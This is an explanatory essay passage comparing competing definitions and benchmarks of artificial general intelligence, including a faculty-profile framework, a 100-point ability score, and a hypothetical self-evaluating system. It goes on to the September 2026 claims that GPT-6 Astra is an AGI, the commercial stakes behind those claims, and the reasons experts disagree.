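In its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind replaced the levels with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues break metacognition into three parts:

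- Metacognitive knowledge covers a system's abilities, limitations, habits and ways of learning.
- Monitoring includes noticing errors, judging how well learning is going and having the right degree of confidence in an answer.
- Control includes correcting errors and choosing a better way to learn.

Of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, metacognition is the closest match to the ability in the original argument. In the counting example, the model monitored its reasoning when it noticed that 8 was wrong, and controlled it when it changed its method. None of the ten faculties includes the ability to change one's own code or weights.

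To profile a system, testers would give the same tasks to it and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty. A system that falls behind in even one faculty does not match human generality. The framework includes metacognition, but nobody can yet measure it reliably. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

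### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of results from human ability tests. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% signifies AGI.

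None of the ten is metacognition. The closest items are a task in which a system infers an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses, and a check on whether it makes up facts. A system can still score higher by judging its own reasoning if that makes its answers more accurate, but a system that gets the same answers without self-evaluation scores just as well.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 lost 10 of the remaining 43 points because it could not store new long-term memories at all, and 7 because it was slow at simple tasks. Equal weights are easy to understand, but the theory doesn't imply that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other abilities 7.8 each, GPT-5's total would fall to about 44%.

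### One imagined system, six results

A hypothetical system makes the differences easier to see. It checks and revises its reasoning very well in mathematics and programming, and it recommends changes to its training that improve the next version. But it forgets what it learned as soon as a task ends, and it judges poorly when answers are hard to check, as in choosing between research plans. In other respects it performs like a typical well-educated adult.

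| Definition | Weight of judging and improving one's own reasoning | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| The book that Legg named | Part of the definition, as "self-understanding" | Arguably an AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | No direct weight | Probably not an AGI, because much paid work has no quick check and requires memory of earlier tasks |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Counts when it speeds up learning | Could do well on ARC-AGI-3, where each game supplies feedback, but would learn some other skills badly |
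| Morris and colleagues | A prerequisite for generality | At least an Emerging AGI, and a Competent one if it matches skilled adults at most tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | One faculty of ten | An uneven profile, probably with at least one faculty below the human median |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No separate score | At most 90%, so not an AGI |

The system's most unusual ability, recommending good changes to its own training, makes almost no difference to whether it counts as an AGI under recent definitions. Burnell and colleagues would give it some credit for understanding how it learns. The other definitions rate a system as it is now, so a better successor counts only once it exists. None of these researchers proposed a definition under which such recommendations are enough to make a model an AGI.

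Forgetting has more effect, but how much depends on how memory is scored. Hendrycks and colleagues score the storage and retrieval of memories separately, so a system that stores nothing new loses all 10 points for storage. Burnell and colleagues count factual knowledge and memories of particular events as parts of one faculty. If testers averaged the two, the system's extensive factual knowledge could hide its inability to remember what happened yesterday.

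The system's poor judgement affects its rating most under the charter and the two Google DeepMind frameworks. It would have more effect under the other definitions if their tests included more tasks without clear answers.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualified.

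Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". In April he had said he was "70 to 80%" of the way there, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*. These statements are compatible if AGI has no exact boundary, but a percentage implies a known endpoint, which he did not describe.

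Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further on 6 September and declared without qualification that AGI had arrived. It was at least his third such claim. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang answered that it already could. He added that Fridman "didn't say forever", so the company need not keep its value (Fortune, 2026). Few researchers accept that test. A company can reach such a value through luck or fashion, and building one takes only some of the skills that people have.

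Between the two claims, Huang told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot. His September statement did not define AGI, so it is unclear whether he still had the billion-dollar company in mind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier agreed on ten tasks and considered success at eight of them strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

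Hardly any well-educated adult could write that screenplay. Forrester, a consultancy, makes a similar objection and points out that Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a more ordinary standard. The two standards can give different results for the same model, and a critic who can choose between them can more easily deny that AGI has arrived.

The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, checked GPT-6 Astra against a much longer list of proposed tests. The list goes back to the Turing test and includes a test where a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and another where a machine has to do ordinary jobs. The society found evidence in the model's favour in several areas, but nobody had tried the model on some of the tests. For the Turing test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

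The AGI Society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra had formalised and verified it. Checking such a proof is impressive, but discovering one takes a different ability.

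Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such failures show a lack of generality only if the definition requires competence at everything. Johnson doubted that anyone could establish that the model was an AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. That is equally a reason not to conclude that the model falls short of AGI.

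### What the speakers stood to gain

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sold it the chips used to train the model. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre and had its own reasons to call the site "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI, which investors valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said that it was "sort of" here. Walsh also called it a marketing term, and added that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

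Hanna and Bender (2025) had made this criticism more generally in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that companies keep the term vague because it attracts investment and public money and helps them avoid accountability. Vagueness does make a claim harder to refute. But the criticism applies better to the September announcements than to the whole field, because the researchers who try to define AGI precisely make such claims easier to test.

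Commercial interests affect who speaks and how boldly, but they don't change whether a model has an ability. Several other participants also have something at stake. ARC Prize's influence depends on people continuing to care about its tests, and Marcus has a public bet on how AI will develop.

AGI also used to have a legal meaning for OpenAI. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights would not extend to that technology. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger. When a journalist asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, connected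 with the company's mission. He could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights.

### The academic cases

Some researchers think general intelligence arrived before GPT-6 Astra. Duignan (2026), in *Chapter 8 AGI-ism*, quotes an article in *Nature* that describes the problem of creating AGI as already "solved". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the achievement to the first large language models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that those models were general because they could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do.

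Agüera y Arcas explained the idea further in September 2026, in an article by Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Predicting the next word is a narrowly defined task, but doing it well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser notes that language and reasoning are separable in people, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not separate in language models.

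On this account, a model does not need to judge its own reasoning to be general, although better judgement would make it more capable. Morris and colleagues accept that generality is essential but object that a model must also be reliable. A model that attempts every kind of task but often fails is general but not very capable. Defenders of the account can answer that people also fail at most specialised tasks, and that a surgeon who can't repair an engine or speak Mandarin still has general intelligence.

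*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the opposite case. It lists problems that developers would have to at least largely solve before anyone could credibly claim AGI. Among other things, a machine would have to learn from about as much experience as a person does, handle situations unlike its training, gain new knowledge without losing the old, and change itself when its surroundings change. It would also have to know what it does and doesn't know. On this view, self-evaluation is therefore only one of many requirements.

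Continual learning is the most persuasive requirement, because people plainly do it and ordinary chatbots do not. Self-knowledge is less persuasive, because people would fail a strict standard too. It works better as a matter of degree, for example by requiring a model to know its limits about as well as an average adult does.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet. He expects such a system to have read far less than people and still learn and reason much better. That is a reasonable research goal, but people don't meet it, so it describes something beyond human general intelligence.

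Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book that Legg named, used GPT-6 Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. If AGI means matching people, this is weak evidence that the model isn't AGI, since a human-level machine would also do only what people can. His other complaint, that the model lacks a creative spark, is more relevant, though he based it on an impression rather than a test.

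Surveys have not settled the matter. In one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show whether they thought some machine already had AGI, and they had not seen the models of 2026.

The economist Basil Halperin, who thinks AGI has "absolutely not" arrived, helped run a survey of several groups, from the public to AI researchers. Roytburg reports that most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Halperin also looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which should rise by roughly one point for each extra point of growth that investors expect. Both measures show what people think AI will do to the economy, but a machine could have general intelligence and still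 be too expensive, slow or tightly regulated to change growth much.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of these researchers would still disagree if they had identical information about a model, because they differ on four matters.

Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether the threshold is a type of ability or a level of performance. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Agüera y Arcas thinks the type of ability is enough. At the other extreme, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define AGI as the point at which an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition. The argument that a model has general intelligence if it judges and improves its own reasoning fits Agüera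 y Arcas's view, since it concerns how a mind works and sets no minimum level of performance.

The level also depends on whom the model is compared with. The 2023 framework uses the median skilled adult, which is a higher standard than the median adult with a secondary education in the 2026 framework. If the task is translating a contract, for example, the skilled adults know both languages, but many adults with a secondary education know only one.

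**Model or whole system.** Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody writes better software for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also warn that if a system can search the internet, a test no longer shows what it remembers, and they say people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

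The imagined system's rating would change if engineers gave it a file of notes to read before each task. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the weights or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, provided the system learns and adapts. His interviewer suspected that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. The notes could cure the system's forgetfulness on Brockman's view, but might only hide it on the interviewer's. On either view, they would not improve the system's judgement about research plans, so they would not help it meet definitions that also require such judgement. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raises the same question about a real model.

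**Average or worst case.** Suppose a system outperforms 90% of people in nine of the ten faculties but only 20% in the tenth, for an average of 83%. Morris and colleagues require good performance at *most* tasks, so they could still call it Competent. Burnell and colleagues would conclude that it lacks human generality. Hendrycks and colleagues add up points across abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another at a score of 57%, but not at their threshold of 100%, which only a system with no weakness can reach.

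The choice between an average and a worst-case standard matters for models that judge themselves well only where answers are easy to check. Their judgement looks excellent when averaged over tasks that are mostly mathematics and programming. A worst-case standard would give more weight to decisions such as which research plan to pursue. It is the better guide for someone who wants to leave a system in charge of varied work, because a single serious blind spot can ruin the rest. However, it is a harsh definition of intelligence, since almost everyone is below average at something.

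**Single threshold or continuum.** Brockman said that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the approach to AGI with a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, whose boundary grows vaguer as one gets closer. From New York it looks like a single destination, but a driver coming in from the east passes through towns that some people include and others don't.

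The comparison with driving to San Francisco explains how informed people can disagree more as models improve. In 2015, every system was so far from the threshold that nobody had to decide whether memory in a notes file counts. The comparison also suggests that some of the disagreement will end without anyone being proved right, because models will meet every definition, just as a driver in the middle of San Francisco has arrived no matter where the city is said to begin.

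Some people think generality is all-or-nothing, so that every model either has it or lacks it, even if nobody can tell which. Until someone can detect the boundary, a sharp one and a vague one will lead to much the same arguments about any particular model.
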